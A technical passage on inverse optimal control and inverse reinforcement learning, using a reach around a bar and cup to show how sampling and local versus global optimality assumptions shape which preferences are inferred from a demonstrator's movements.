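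They tried this on a simulated two-joint arm that reaches forward in 1.2 seconds, with five candidate features such as joint torque and hand velocity. They added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint. The single-level method took 0.55 seconds on average, and the bilevel method took 8.2 seconds. Half of the noise combinations gave an error of at most about 2.4 degrees in the recovered movement, and few produced a large error in the weights. They report that earlier work had found large errors with inverse KKT at noise of as little as 0.1 degrees. In some cases the weights were wrong although the movement fitted well, because features such as joint velocity and jerk have similar effects and one can substitute for another.

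For a stuck demonstrator, replacing the two-level problem with a single-level one can change the recovered weights as well as the speed. In a true bilevel problem, the inner search returns the global optimum. At the bar with the cup, that is a path on the left unless the cup weight exceeds $0.4\,a$, so the outer search has to raise the cup weight until the fitted path moves to the right, where the recorded paths are. This produces the same spurious preference as before, even though the method uses no partition function. The KKT conditions also hold on the long path, so the single-level method can fit the reaches on the right with a cup weight of zero.

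Bečanović and colleagues regard this looseness as a weakness, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient and the fitted movement may be a saddle point or a maximum. That did not happen in their simulations, and they expect recordings of real people to guide the search towards minima. A second-order check would show whether a given fitted movement is a minimum. The result can also depend on the starting point. Their algorithm starts from a movement that is optimal for a first guess at the weights, and if that movement passes the bar on the left, a search by small steps may never move it to the other side. Starting from the recorded reach avoids this.

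Their method cannot yet handle the bar because it allows only equality constraints, and "do not pass through the bar" is an inequality. They argue that people normally move well within their limits, which is true of a hand that leaves a margin round the bar, but a hand that grazes the end of the bar is exactly at the limit. They call their results preliminary because most of the candidate cost functions were convex, each fit used a single simulated movement, and they used no human data.

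## What happens when the alternatives are sampled

Many methods keep the full partition function of the maximum entropy model and estimate it from a sample of trajectories. Their stated objective is globally normalized, but the estimate includes only the trajectories that the sampler produced. In practice, the method is local if every sample passes the bar on the right, and global if the samples pass on both sides.

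The standard technique is importance sampling. The observer draws $M$ trajectories $\tau_j$ from a distribution $q$, the proposal, and computes

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)} .$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the proposal sampling some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is right on average if $q$ gives some probability to every feasible trajectory, but a single finite sample can still miss most of $Z$.

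### One sample on the left

Suppose the proposal puts 99% of its mass on the long right side of the bar and 1% on the short left side, and we draw 100 samples. The probability that none of them lands on the left is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If none does, the estimated $Z$ covers only the right side, and the fit gives the local answer, $a = 10$. For the case where some do land on the left, assume that the samples on each visited side represent the scatter there exactly, so that only their number matters. The demonstrator is again the one who always goes right and doesn't mind the cup.

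| Samples on the left | Probability | Fitted $a$, no cup | Cup weight $w$, 20 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.3 or less | 8.7 or more |

A single left sample moves the estimate to 1.6, the value of the exact global fit. The proposal rarely goes left, so the observer divides that sample's weight by a small probability, and it counts 99 times as much as a right sample of the same cost. Two observers with the same data and code but different random seeds can disagree about whether this person minds the cup.

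A real left sample must also be a fairly good path to lower the estimate. Its length plus $y^2/2$ must be below the recorded average of 1.45, which means that it deviates from the best left path by less than about 0.95. A sample that deviates more raises the estimate slightly above 10.

A better sampler therefore gives a worse estimate when the demonstrator is stuck. With 300 samples, the chance of missing the left falls to 5%, and the chance of a badly wrong weight rises to 95%. With many more samples, the estimate settles at 1.6.

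### Samples near the demonstration

The oldest methods for continuous movements sample alternatives by perturbing the demonstration. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) described a simulated point's path by ten parameters, added noise to them, and recorded 50 paths around the demonstrated one. In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) also sampled close to the demonstrations, and wrote that their method "only requires local optimality of demonstrated trajectories".

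Whether such samples reach the other side depends on the size of the noise. If the samples differ only in where the hand passes the bar, with Gaussian noise centred on the recorded point, 0.51 to the right, a sample has to shift left by at least 0.65 to pass on the left. With a standard deviation of 0.28, 1% of the samples pass on the left and 49% hit the bar. Halving the standard deviation leaves about two samples in a million on the left, so a thousand samples, like a hundred, would almost certainly include none there. Finn and colleagues saw something similar in simulated robot tasks, where more samples generally did not improve the earlier methods, because the samples all came from the same distribution.

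One of those earlier methods, *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a uniform proposal, according to Finn and colleagues. Uniform samples reach both sides of the bar, but few of them are good paths. If a good path has to stay within 0.3 of the best one at ten separate moments, and the samples are uniform between −1 and 1 at each, only about six in a million qualify. So although the proposal covers every basin in principle, a sample small enough to compute may contain no useful path from any of them.

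The path integral methods also left out the division by $q$. On the right side of the bar, samples that scatter with variance $v$ and count equally give a fitted weight of

$$a = 10 - \frac{1}{v} .$$

The samples are already concentrated near the best path, so the cost only has to account for the remaining concentration in the recorded reaches. If the samples have a variance of 1, the estimated weight is 9. If they scatter as much as the recorded reaches, it is zero. This error differs from the one the left side causes, and it affects any demonstrator, stuck or not. Finn and colleagues tested it on a simulated point mass with a known distribution of paths. Without importance weights, their method recovered about the right average path but greatly overestimated the variance, which is consistent with a cost weight that is too low.

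Aghasadeghi and Bretl started with 50 perturbed paths. After each fit, they computed the path that was optimal under the current cost, added it to the set, and fitted again. In the bar example, this step can turn a local method into a global one. With 50 right-side samples of variance 1, the estimate is 9, and adding the best left-side path lowers it to about 3.2. Without importance weights, each additional copy of that path lowers the estimate further. If the solver starts from the recorded reach and stays on the right, it never finds the left-side path, and the method remains local.

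### Samplers that follow the cost

In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues replaced the fixed proposal with an adaptive one. The best proposal for estimating $Z$ is the model's own distribution, proportional to $e^{-c}$, but nobody can sample from it directly while the cost is unknown. So they trained a controller alongside the cost. In each round, they drew trajectories from the controller, updated the cost using all the samples so far, and improved the controller under the new cost.

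This sampler moves toward good alternatives, but it has trouble getting from one side of the bar to the other. Its trajectory distribution is a single Gaussian, so it can cover only one side well at a time. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive controllers also keeps each step small. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a limit of 1, the average passing point can shift by at most 0.14 per round. From the right end of the bar, the next steps to the left all lead into it and raise the cost.

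The starting point therefore decides which side the sampler explores. Guided cost learning can start from a controller fitted to the demonstrations, which begins on the right and probably stays there, or from a random controller, which may settle on the left. Finn and colleagues add the demonstrations to the samples when they work with small batches, because otherwise the likelihood often has no maximum. If no sample is as good as the demonstrations, larger weights always make the demonstrations look more probable. Adding the demonstrations also means that $Z$ includes both sides when the controller is on the left and the demonstrations are on the right. Finn and colleagues also keep old samples, so $Z$ still includes a side after the controller has left it.

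A robot experiment shows how local a learned cost can be. Finn and colleagues guided a robot's arm through 30 demonstrations of pouring almonds from one cup into another, and learned a cost and a controller together. That controller got 84.7% of the almonds into the target cup, while a new controller trained on the learned cost got 34% in. They write that the cost is local "due to the choice of sampling distribution", and that for complex skills it is possible to keep the controller and discard the cost. The controller is enough for an engineer who wants the robot to pour, but someone who wants to know what a person's movements minimize needs the cost.

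Langevin dynamics samples without a controller. Starting from some sequence of commands $u$, it repeatedly moves a little way down the slope of the cost and adds Gaussian noise $z$:

$$u_{s+1} = u_s - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\, \nabla c(u_s) + \delta z_s .$$

With small steps and enough time, the sequence visits trajectories in proportion to $e^{-c}$, on both sides of any obstacle it can cross. But the expected wait for a crossing grows roughly in proportion to $e^B$, where $B$ is the height of the ridge between the sides. A ridge of 10 units lengthens the wait by a factor of about 22,000. In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) learned costs from recorded highway driving. They used 64 steps and started with all controls at zero, so that the car drives straight on, which is usually a sensible guess on a highway.

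Samples that cover only the wrong basin distort the fit more than samples that cover both. Suppose the bar is a steep penalty instead of a hard limit, so that it has a slope to follow. The straight path meets the bar 0.14 from its left end and 0.51 from its right end, and a penalty that falls off towards the nearer end pushes the path left. All the samples then pass the cup, while all the recorded reaches avoid it. Matching the average length and scatter gives $a \approx 1.1$, lower than the exact global fit. The cup weight rises with every update, but the cup adds the same amount to every left path, so no increase drives the samples away. With the mild prior used throughout and 20 reaches, the weight stops at 500. A real cup would have a slope of its own and eventually push the samples round the other side.

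Xu, Xie and colleagues also tried replacing the sampler with an optimizer, which returns one path for each starting point. They trained a second network to supply better starting points for either method, and they expect these to help find the best modes (separate low-cost regions) of the cost. But the network learns from where the sampler moves its proposals, so if the early proposals all end up on one side, its training includes no examples from the other.

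### Matching over a short horizon

A demonstrator's route and the details of their movement appear on different time scales, and some methods compare only short stretches of movement. In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu sample command sequences for the next $K$ steps from a Gaussian around the current plan. They weight these samples by cost, compare them with the demonstrated stretches that begin at the same time, update the cost, execute one step and repeat. They say this gives "a local rather than a global solution" in exchange for speed in large problems.

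In the bar example, a horizon shorter than half the reach ends before the hand gets to the bar, so no sample shows that the left side is shorter overall or that it has a cup beside it. Once the hand has passed the bar, only the side it took can still be sampled. The two routes can be compared only if the horizon is long enough and the samples early in the reach spread to both sides.

In a test on a simulated hopping robot, with tasks of 1,000 steps, the return levelled off at about 1,100 with a horizon of $K = 5$ but exceeded 3,000 with $K = 20$ and $K = 100$. Using $K = 100$ took more than ten times as many simulation steps as $K = 20$ for almost no gain. A short horizon can therefore be harmless when good behaviour can be recognised within it. But the hopper's task has no alternative route that is rewarded only at the end, so the result does not carry over to a detour.

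Xu, Gao and Hsu also prove that, if every short match is close, the mismatch in the states visited grows at most linearly with the length of the task. This guarantees good imitation, including of a stuck demonstrator's detour. They warn that local optimization may tie the learned cost to the optimizer used in learning. A robot whose solver can find the left side may then use the cost in a region where no samples were drawn.

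### Alternatives from a solver

Newer work continues in both directions. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still estimates $Z$ by importance sampling from a control policy, as guided cost learning does, and focuses on the long wait for demonstrations and samples before training can proceed. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* criticizes local sampling because perturbed demonstrations may contain too few informative bad trajectories. Its method, MO-IRL, generates every alternative by running an optimal control solver under the current cost.

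MO-IRL starts with small weights on all features and computes the optimal path under them. It then searches for weights that make the demonstration more probable than this path, and accepts the new weights if the solver's new path is closer to the demonstration in cost or in features. In the robot tests, an early round produced a path that went straight for the target and through the obstacles, which no small perturbation of the demonstration would do. That path served as an alternative in the next round. The method can work with only the latest path in $Z$.

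On a simulated seven-joint arm with four obstacles and 37 features, MO-IRL needed 14 sampled paths and 22 seconds. The method of Aghasadeghi and Bretl, which mixes perturbed and optimized paths, needed 55 paths and 51 seconds. Under the true cost, the two learned movements were 14% and 18% worse than the demonstration. A path integral method with 20 perturbed demonstrations left the arm almost motionless. The researchers attribute this failure to two conflicting features, one favouring movement towards the goal and the other opposing movement away from the start, so it probably isn't evidence that samples from farther away work better.

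The tests also could not reveal any harm from wider sampling, because the demonstrations too came from a solver, run with known weights. MO-IRL was not tested on a demonstrator who had taken a worse side than the solver would find. In the bar example, all its weights would start at 0.01, and with equal weights on path length and the cup, passing the cup adds a larger penalty than a detour of 0.4. A solver that finds the global optimum would therefore go right immediately and match the recorded side. Since neither path passes the cup, nothing would lower the cup weight, and the inferred preference would come from the initial weights rather than from the demonstrator.

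### When missing samples lose information

Missing the other side seems lucky in all these examples, but it can also discard evidence. If a demonstrator compares both sides before every reach, using the true weight of 10, and goes left past the harmless cup all 20 times, perturbations of these reaches stay on the left. The fit then loses the evidence in the choice of side, as it does with the local likelihood. This loss barely changes the fitted $a$, which is 10 without samples on the right and about 11 with them.

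With samples on both sides, the observer can be almost certain that the cup weight is below 4, the value at which the two sides would be equally good. Without samples on the right, the observer still has only the prior for this weight, which leaves a 21% chance that it is above 4 and that this person would rather go the long way round.

The right side makes up only 1.8% of $Z$ under the true cost, so an observer who checks the samples against the true cost, or a good estimate of it, would see nothing important missing. But under a cup weight of 6 it makes up 88%, and this large share rules out such a weight. The samples therefore also have to cover trajectories that would be attractive under the wrong costs. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* notes that, as a result, every method of this kind may fit a cost under which trajectories outside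 the sample are more probable than the demonstration.

### Checking coverage

The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size, $(\sum_j w_j)^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$, where $w_j = e^{-c(\tau_j)}/q(\tau_j)$ is the weight of sample $j$. It equals $M$ when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one sample dominates. It is misleading when the samples miss a basin. If all 100 samples land on the right and scatter as the model with $a = 10$ predicts, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, although 98% of $Z$ is missing. If one sample lands on the left, the samples cover both sides, but that one carries 98% of the total weight and the effective sample size drops to about 1.

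Repeating the fit with new random seeds is a slightly better check. When the proposal puts 1% of its mass on the left, some fits give 10 and others about 1.6, and the disagreement reveals the problem. But with two samples in a million on the left, every seed gives 10, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that the samples cover both sides.

Counting the samples in each basin is more reliable. For obstacles in a plane, the observer can sort paths by which side of each obstacle they pass, which gives the homotopy classes that de Groot and colleagues use in planning. If a basin has a share $p$ of the proposal, about $3/p$ samples give a 95% chance of at least one sample from it. It is better to draw a fixed number of samples from every known class and weight them accordingly.

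Counting only works for basins the observer knows about. To look for others, the observer can run a solver from many starting paths, under the fitted cost and several rejected ones, and see whether it finds a cheaper path of a kind that the sample lacks. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's procedure does part of this check by adding optimal paths until the cost difference between the demonstration and the best alternative stops changing much, but it may also stop because the solver keeps returning to the same basin. The starting paths should come from somewhere other than the demonstration. *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (Byravan, Monfort and colleagues, 2015) addresses the related problem of finding good reference paths for local methods when no demonstration is available. A coarse graph of the workspace that includes both ends of the bar would supply a starting path on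 each side.

Once the sample covers both sides, the observer can fit the weights twice, with and without the samples from the side the demonstrator never used. At the bar, the two fits give 1.6 and 10, or cup weights of 7.7 and zero. A large difference means the result depends on assuming that the demonstrator compared the sides. The observer should then choose the set of alternatives deliberately instead of leaving it to the sampler.

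## Why local evidence cannot separate a local optimum from a global one

An observer using a local fit infers no dislike of the cup, which is correct if the demonstrator is stuck at a local optimum and indifferent to the cup. But the observer would infer the same about a person who goes right to avoid the cup, and seeing more reaches on the right would not change that inference.

### The argument in three premises

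1. The local likelihood depends on a cost only through its slope and curvature at the recorded trajectories.
2. Two costs can have the same slope and curvature there and still differ on trajectories farther away.
3. That difference can decide whether the recorded trajectory is the global optimum or only a local one.

Two cost functions can give the recorded data exactly the same likelihood even if the demonstrator's path is only a local optimum under one and the global optimum under the other.

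Premise 1 is clear from the formula, which contains only $g$ and $H$. For the other two, take a cost $c$ under which the recorded trajectory $\tau^*$ is a local optimum with a cost gap of $G$. Choose a distance $\varepsilon$ so small that no trajectory within $2\varepsilon$ of $\tau^*$ costs less than $\tau^*$. Let $h(\tau)$ be a smooth function that is 0 within $\varepsilon$ of $\tau^*$, rises to 1 at a distance of $2\varepsilon$, and stays at 1 beyond it. The new cost is

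$$c'(\tau) = c(\tau) + B\,h(\tau), \qquad B > G .$$

The cost is unchanged within $\varepsilon$ of $\tau^*$, so its slope and curvature there stay the same. Every trajectory beyond $2\varepsilon$ now costs $B$ more, which exceeds any advantage it had over $\tau^*$, so $\tau^*$ is the global optimum. Conversely, lowering the cost of some distant trajectory far enough makes a global optimum only local.

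Recorded reaches vary, so $h$ has to be zero around all of them. The bar makes this easy, because $h$ can be 0 on the whole right side and 1 on the whole left. This $h$ is the cup feature, and its weight $w$ corresponds to $B$.

The argument also covers methods based on stationarity conditions, because these ignore curvature and so use even less information. Researchers still use them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) treats each demonstration as a local optimum that satisfies the KKT conditions and uses it to infer an unknown constraint. If an unseen obstacle blocks the left side of the bar, a reach on the right never touches it, so the obstacle's multiplier is zero and the obstacle drops out of the stationarity equation. The conditions therefore cannot show whether the left side is open.

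### Two demonstrators with the same movements

Suppose two people each reach round the bar 20 times and go right every time. Both have a weight of 10 on length and deviation, but the stuck demonstrator has a cup weight of 0 and the cautious one has a cup weight of 8.

| | Cost of best left path | Cost of best right path | Global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck demonstrator | 10 | 14 | Left |
| Cautious demonstrator | 18 | 14 | Right |

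On the right side the two costs are identical, so both people scatter around the same path with the same variance of 0.1. The cautious demonstrator may well compare the sides before every reach. Under the maximum entropy model, this person goes right 98.2% of the time and has a 70% chance of going right on 20 reaches out of 20.

Under the local likelihood, the posterior over the cup weight $w$ is the same as the prior for both people. The probability that $w$ exceeds 4, which would make the right side the global optimum, therefore stays at 21% whether we observe 20 reaches or 20,000.

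Under the globally normalized likelihood, each reach on the right is about 55 times as probable with $w = 8$ as with $w = 0$, and 20 reaches together are about $5 \times 10^{34}$ times as probable. The fitted cup weight is 7.7 for both people, which is nearly right for the cautious demonstrator and badly wrong for the stuck one. Any method that receives only these reaches must give the same answer for both people. The globally normalized likelihood favors the large weight because it is built on the assumption that both people compared the sides.

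A robot that serves one of these two demonstrators can make two mistakes. Passing the cup on the left for the cautious demonstrator raises the cost from 14 to 18, and passing it on the right for the stuck demonstrator raises the cost from 10 to 14. Both mistakes add 4 units, so neither is the safer error.

### When a shared feature helps

Premise 2 holds only if the family of costs is large enough to contain both versions. But most observers use a short list of features, so a weight they learn on one side of the bar also applies on the other. The slope and curvature on the right might then determine the cost on the left.

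Whether they do depends on the features. Suppose there are numbers $v_k$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_k v_k \nabla f_k = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k v_k \nabla^2 f_k = 0$$

at every recorded trajectory. The observer can then add any multiple of $v_k$ to the weights without changing the local likelihood. If the combination $\sum_k v_k f_k$ also has different values on the two sides, the data leave the cost gap undetermined. The cup is the simplest case, because it has no slope or curvature anywhere on the right. When length and deviation share a single weight and there is no cup feature, no such combination exists, and the observer correctly finds that a person with no other preferences is losing 4 units.

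Length can also carry information when it has a weight of its own, provided that it varies near the demonstration. In the idealized reach it doesn't, but in a real one it does. Suppose the hand passes the end of the bar at a margin $m$, and the cost is

$$a \cdot \text{length}(m) + \tfrac{k}{2}(m - 0.3)^2 ,$$

so that the demonstrator would most like a margin of 0.3 but gives up some of it to shorten the path. With $a = 10$ and $k = 166$, the hand passes at an average margin of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.076. At that margin the length has a slope of 1.66 and a curvature of 0.73. The average gives the observer one equation and the scatter gives another:

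$$1.66\,a = k\,(0.3 - 0.2), \qquad 0.73\,a + k = \frac{1}{0.076^2} .$$

The solution is the true pair of weights. Under these weights, the best path on the left costs 12.5, compared with 18.0 on the right, so the observer can compute the gap of about 5.4 without having seen any reaches on the left.

This calculation assumed that the preferred margin is known. If it is not, there are two equations and three unknowns. A demonstrator who prefers a margin of 0.2 and does not care about length ($a = 0$, $k = 173$) produces the same average and scatter. For that demonstrator, the two sides are equally good, so the gap is zero.

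### What other starting points add

Reaches from other positions give more equations. If the observer moves both the start and the target twice as far from the bar, length rises less steeply with the margin. The demonstrator who cares about length then passes at 0.227 instead of 0.2, while the one who cares only about the margin stays at 0.2. With a hundred reaches at each distance, the shift is about 2.5 standard errors.

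Changing the starting point doesn't help the observer learn the cup weight if every reach stays on the right. With the idealized cup feature, reaches on the left would be uninformative too, because the feature is 1 everywhere on that side. But a real cup bothers people less from farther away, so suppose the feature on the left is $e^{-y}$, where positive $y$ means farther from the cup. A person with a cup weight of 8 then passes the cup at $y = 0.49$ on average, and an indifferent person passes at zero. If the observer finds starting points from which both people go left, 20 reaches give the average to within about 0.07, so the local likelihood easily separates the two. The estimated weight also applies at the original start because the cup feature is the same there. The cautious demonstrator's best left path from that start now has a cost of 16.1, and the right side is still better. The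 reaches need not be globally optimal, but at least one must pass near the cup.

Levine and Koltun's test on the plane had this kind of coverage, and its features could represent the true reward. They also compared their method with Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV, which learns the value of each state (the best total reward obtainable from there) instead of the reward. OptV had difficulty extending the reward to unseen parts of the plane, which Levine and Koltun attribute to value features that impose no meaningful structure on the reward.

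They acknowledge that even their Gaussian process method relies on features to extend the reward to places nobody visited. The estimate at a new point depends on how closely its features match those of points on the recorded paths. At the bar, all those points have a cup feature of zero, so the data do not show how much a difference in that feature should matter. The method's prior favours leaving features out, so the learned reward would not depend on the cup, which is again right for the stuck demonstrator but wrong for the cautious one.

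### Fitting locally and solving globally

To check for a stuck demonstrator, the observer can fit the weights with a local method, find the globally best path under the fitted cost, and measure how much lower its cost is than that of the recorded path. The search has to cover both sides of the bar, because a solver that improves the recorded reach in small steps stays on the same side and finds no gap.

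The check also needs a local fit. Under the globally normalized fit to the stuck demonstrator's 20 reaches, the left path has a cost of 16.6 and the right path 12.5, so the check finds no gap because the fit already attributes it to the cup.

A positive gap has at least three explanations:

| What is really the case | Gap the observer computes | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is stuck | 4 | 4 |
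| The demonstrator avoids the cup, which is missing from the features | 4 | 0 |
| The demonstrator cares only about the margin, and the observer wrongly assumes that they prefer 0.3 | 5.4 | 0 |

The right response depends on what caused the gap. If the demonstrator is stuck in a local optimum, the robot should take the lower-cost path. If the cost function is missing a feature, the observer should add it. If the fit is inaccurate, the observer needs better data or a better model. The observer can't tell from the gap alone which response is right.

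Adding features until the gap closes is especially risky, because any feature present only on the left closes it once its weight exceeds 4. If the observer includes the cup but keeps its prior, the computed gap is $4 - w$ when $w < 4$ and zero otherwise. The probability of a gap is then 79%, the prior probability that $w < 4$.

Errors in the size of $a$ matter less, because any positive $a$ makes the left side better. With a shared weight and 20 reaches, the standard error of $a$ is about 3.2, so the gap is 4 units with a standard error of about 1.3. With inverse KKT, the observer chooses the scale of the weights, so the number of units is arbitrary. The observer can still express the gap as extra length, which here is 0.4 at any scale.

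The size of the gap can help distinguish the two explanations, given evidence about how people behave. In Warburton's tablet task, people seldom tolerated more than a small detour, so a missing feature is more plausible when the long side is 40% longer. But Ganesh's participants kept their muscles far more tense than they needed to. These experiments can inform the prior for a particular task, but they are too imprecise to classify one person from one gap.

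### Requiring a certificate of global optimality

Another response is to accept only costs under which the demonstration is globally best, which narrows the range of possible answers. At the bar with $a = 10$, local optimality allows every cup weight, while global optimality allows only weights of at least 4. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* proves a similar result for unknown constraints. Global optimality requires, in addition to the KKT conditions, that all lower-cost trajectories be infeasible. An observer who can examine all of those trajectories therefore learns at least as much by assuming global optimality as by assuming local optimality. In practice observers examine only a sample, and in the paper's tests with nonlinear dynamics the local method learned more. If the demonstrator is stuck at a local optimum that is not global,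 the additional requirement is false, and whatever the observer learns from it is wrong.

In one setting, *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) assumes only that the continuous part of a demonstration is locally optimal and the discrete part is feasible. In the bar example, the shape of the path would then be evidence about the cost, but the side it passed on would show only that the demonstrator could go that way.

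An observer who requires global optimality needs a way to prove it. Lasserre (2011), in *Inverse polynomial optimization*, provides one for polynomial costs and constraints. He considers an engineer who has a questionable cost $f$ and a solution $x_0$ from a local optimizer. Lasserre looks for the cost $\tilde f$ closest to $f$ under which $x_0$ is the global optimum. If the two costs are close enough, the engineer may decide that searching for a better solution is not worth the effort.

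The proof of optimality is an identity,

$$\tilde f(x) - \tilde f(x_0) = \sigma_0(x) + \sum_j \sigma_j(x)\, g_j(x) ,$$

where the feasible set consists of the points with every $g_j(x) \ge 0$, and each $\sigma_j$ is a sum of squared polynomials. The right-hand side cannot be negative at a feasible point, so no feasible point has a lower cost than $x_0$. Once the observer limits the degree of the polynomials, finding the closest $\tilde f$ is a convex problem (a semidefinite program).

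The idealized reach is small enough to do by hand. Let $z$ be 0 on the right and 1 on the left. With a cup weight of zero, the cost is

$$f = 14 - 4z + 5y^2 ,$$

and the recorded path is $z = 0$, $y = 0$. Measured by the total change in the coefficients, the smallest sufficient change adds $4z$. The new cost minus its value at the recorded path is $5y^2$, which is a square, so the certificate is complete. The added term is a cup weight of 4. Since the stuck demonstrator has a weight of 0 and the cautious demonstrator a weight of 8, the smallest change is wrong for both.

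Both sides cost 14 under the new cost function. This tie is expected, because Lasserre proves that, under a technical condition, the smallest change that makes the observed point optimal leaves it tied with a point that used to be better. The observer therefore infers the weakest preference that makes the detour optimal.

The certificate is more useful in the fit-then-solve check. When the coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the total change in the coefficients is an upper bound on the cost gap under the original cost. At the bar, the total change and the gap are both 4. If a local fit needs almost no change, this bound proves that the demonstration is almost globally optimal under that fit, so the observer does not have to rely on a solver's global search. *The Moment-SOS hierarchy* (2018) suggests the same test for deciding when a local optimizer may stop. The test does not show whether the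 fitted cost is the demonstrator's.

### Certificates for whole movements

Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, extend the idea to movements that unfold over time. Let $L(x,u)$ be the cost per unit of time in state $x$ under command $u$, and let the state change at the rate $f(x,u)$. The certificate is a function $\varphi(t,x)$ that is zero at the target at the final time and satisfies

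$$L(x,u) + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial t} + \nabla_x \varphi \cdot f(x,u) \ge 0$$

for all times, states and commands, with equality along the demonstration. Adding up this inequality along any feasible trajectory shows that its cost is at least $\varphi$ at the start, and the demonstration costs exactly that much. Unlike Pontryagin's conditions, the inequality has to hold on both sides of an obstacle. If the conditions fail by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in a relaxed version, the demonstration is within $2\varepsilon$ of the global optimum.

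The observer chooses a class of possible costs and searches it for the one with the smallest $\varepsilon$. In a test with a linear system and a quadratic cost, Rouot and Lasserre recovered the true cost with $\varepsilon$ below 0.00001. When they left the squared command out of the class, $\varepsilon$ rose to 0.31. They treat a large $\varepsilon$ as a strong sign that the class is too small, but this diagnosis is wrong for a stuck demonstrator. With $a$ fixed at 10 and no cup feature, $\varepsilon$ cannot fall below 2, because the recorded path is 4 units worse than the best one. Adding the cup feature brings $\varepsilon$ to zero, but the resulting cost includes a preference that the demonstrator does not have.

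A small $\varepsilon$ can also mislead when the demonstrations are globally optimal. In one test the true aim was to arrive as soon as possible, so every demonstration ran at full speed, with $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = 1$. The search recovered an equivalent of the true cost with $\varepsilon \approx 0.04$. With a larger class of candidate costs, it instead found $(1 - u_1^2 - u_2^2)^2$, with $\varepsilon = 0$. That cost is zero for any movement at full speed, wherever it goes. In a simpler example, Rouot and Lasserre say that the same cost has no physical meaning.

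Problem size is a further obstacle. Their program handled up to six or seven variables, counting time, states and commands. A two-joint arm already has seven, with four states, two commands and time.

### Projecting onto the set of global minimizers

Real movements are noisy, so they may not be exactly optimal under any cost in the observer's family. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, therefore measure the distance from the recorded movement to the closest global optimum of any cost whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. A large distance means the observer should redesign the features.

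Computing the distance is hard even in favourable cases, but a search over the weights gives an upper bound and a semidefinite program gives a lower one. If the lower bound exceeds the error the observer can accept, no weights fit well enough. In a two-dimensional example with 100 noisy points, the true average distance was 4.09. The search matched it, and the lower bound was 3.78. Minimizing the KKT residual gave an average distance of 6.98, because that method can choose very poor weights when no cost fits exactly.

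The method assumes that every feature is a smooth convex function and that the feasible set is convex. The numerical bounds also require the features to be quadratic and any constraints to be linear. Under the convexity assumptions, the KKT conditions are enough to prove global optimality (given a mild condition on the constraints), and Bečanović and colleagues use them to describe the set. The method is global only because these assumptions make every local optimum a global one.

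The bar violates the second assumption. If an observer could still compute the projection there using only the shared length-and-deviation feature, the set of global optima would contain only the best left path. The recorded hand is 0.65 away from that path at the bar, so the observer would reject the features, which is correct for the cautious demonstrator but wrong for the stuck one. With the cup added, any cup weight above 29% of the total makes the best right path a global optimum. The distance from that path to the set of global optima then drops to zero, and the observer accepts a spurious preference.

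For nonconvex costs, Bečanović and colleagues propose measuring the distance to the nearest local minimizer instead, with a second-order check to exclude maxima and saddle points. The best right path passes this check with any cup weight, including zero, so the extended method would no longer reject the stuck demonstrator's features, but it would also no longer test whether the demonstration is globally optimal.

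## Modelling the choice of side apart from the movement

The likelihoods so far either compare both sides of the bar or ignore one of them. An observer can avoid this choice by giving the side a model of its own. Every trajectory passes the bar on one side, so any distribution over trajectories splits into two factors:

$$p(\tau) = P(\text{side})\; p(\tau \mid \text{side}) .$$

The second factor describes how the hand moves once the side is settled, and a local likelihood can supply it. In the maximum entropy model, the same cost also fixes the first factor, because the probability of a side is its share of the partition function. For the bar with the cup beside its left end, this gives

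$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = -0.4\,a + w .$$

The observer can keep the model of the movement and let the choice of side depend on the cost, what the demonstrator did last, and where their planning starts.

### A bias towards the previous side

In the case without the cup, we can add a bias $b$ to the log odds in favour of whichever side the last reach took. For the demonstrator who always goes right, the log odds of going right are then $-0.4a + b$ on every reach after the first. The slope of the average log likelihood with respect to $a$ is the same as in the globally normalized fit, including the term $-0.4\,P(\text{left})$ that lowered $a$. The slope with respect to $b$ is $P(\text{left})$, which is always positive, so the fit raises $b$ until the left side has almost no probability. The term that lowered $a$ then becomes negligible, and $a$ returns to its true value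 of 10. A robot that plans with this cost but without the bias goes left.

With 20 reaches and the same mild prior as the cup weight had, the fit stops at $b \approx 7.7$ and $a \approx 8.9$, the same values the global fit reached with a cup weight in place of the bias. The match shows that these reaches cannot distinguish a cup weight from a bias. If the observer includes both, the log odds depend only on their sum, $w + b$, so reaches on the right cannot separate the two, however many are observed.

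The split between the cup and the bias then depends on the prior. With the same prior on both, the fit gives each about 4.3. This exceeds $0.4a$, which is about 3.7, so the robot goes right to avoid a cup that may be harmless. If the prior on the bias is twice as wide, the cup's share is only a fifth of the sum and the robot goes left.

### Left and right as discrete choices

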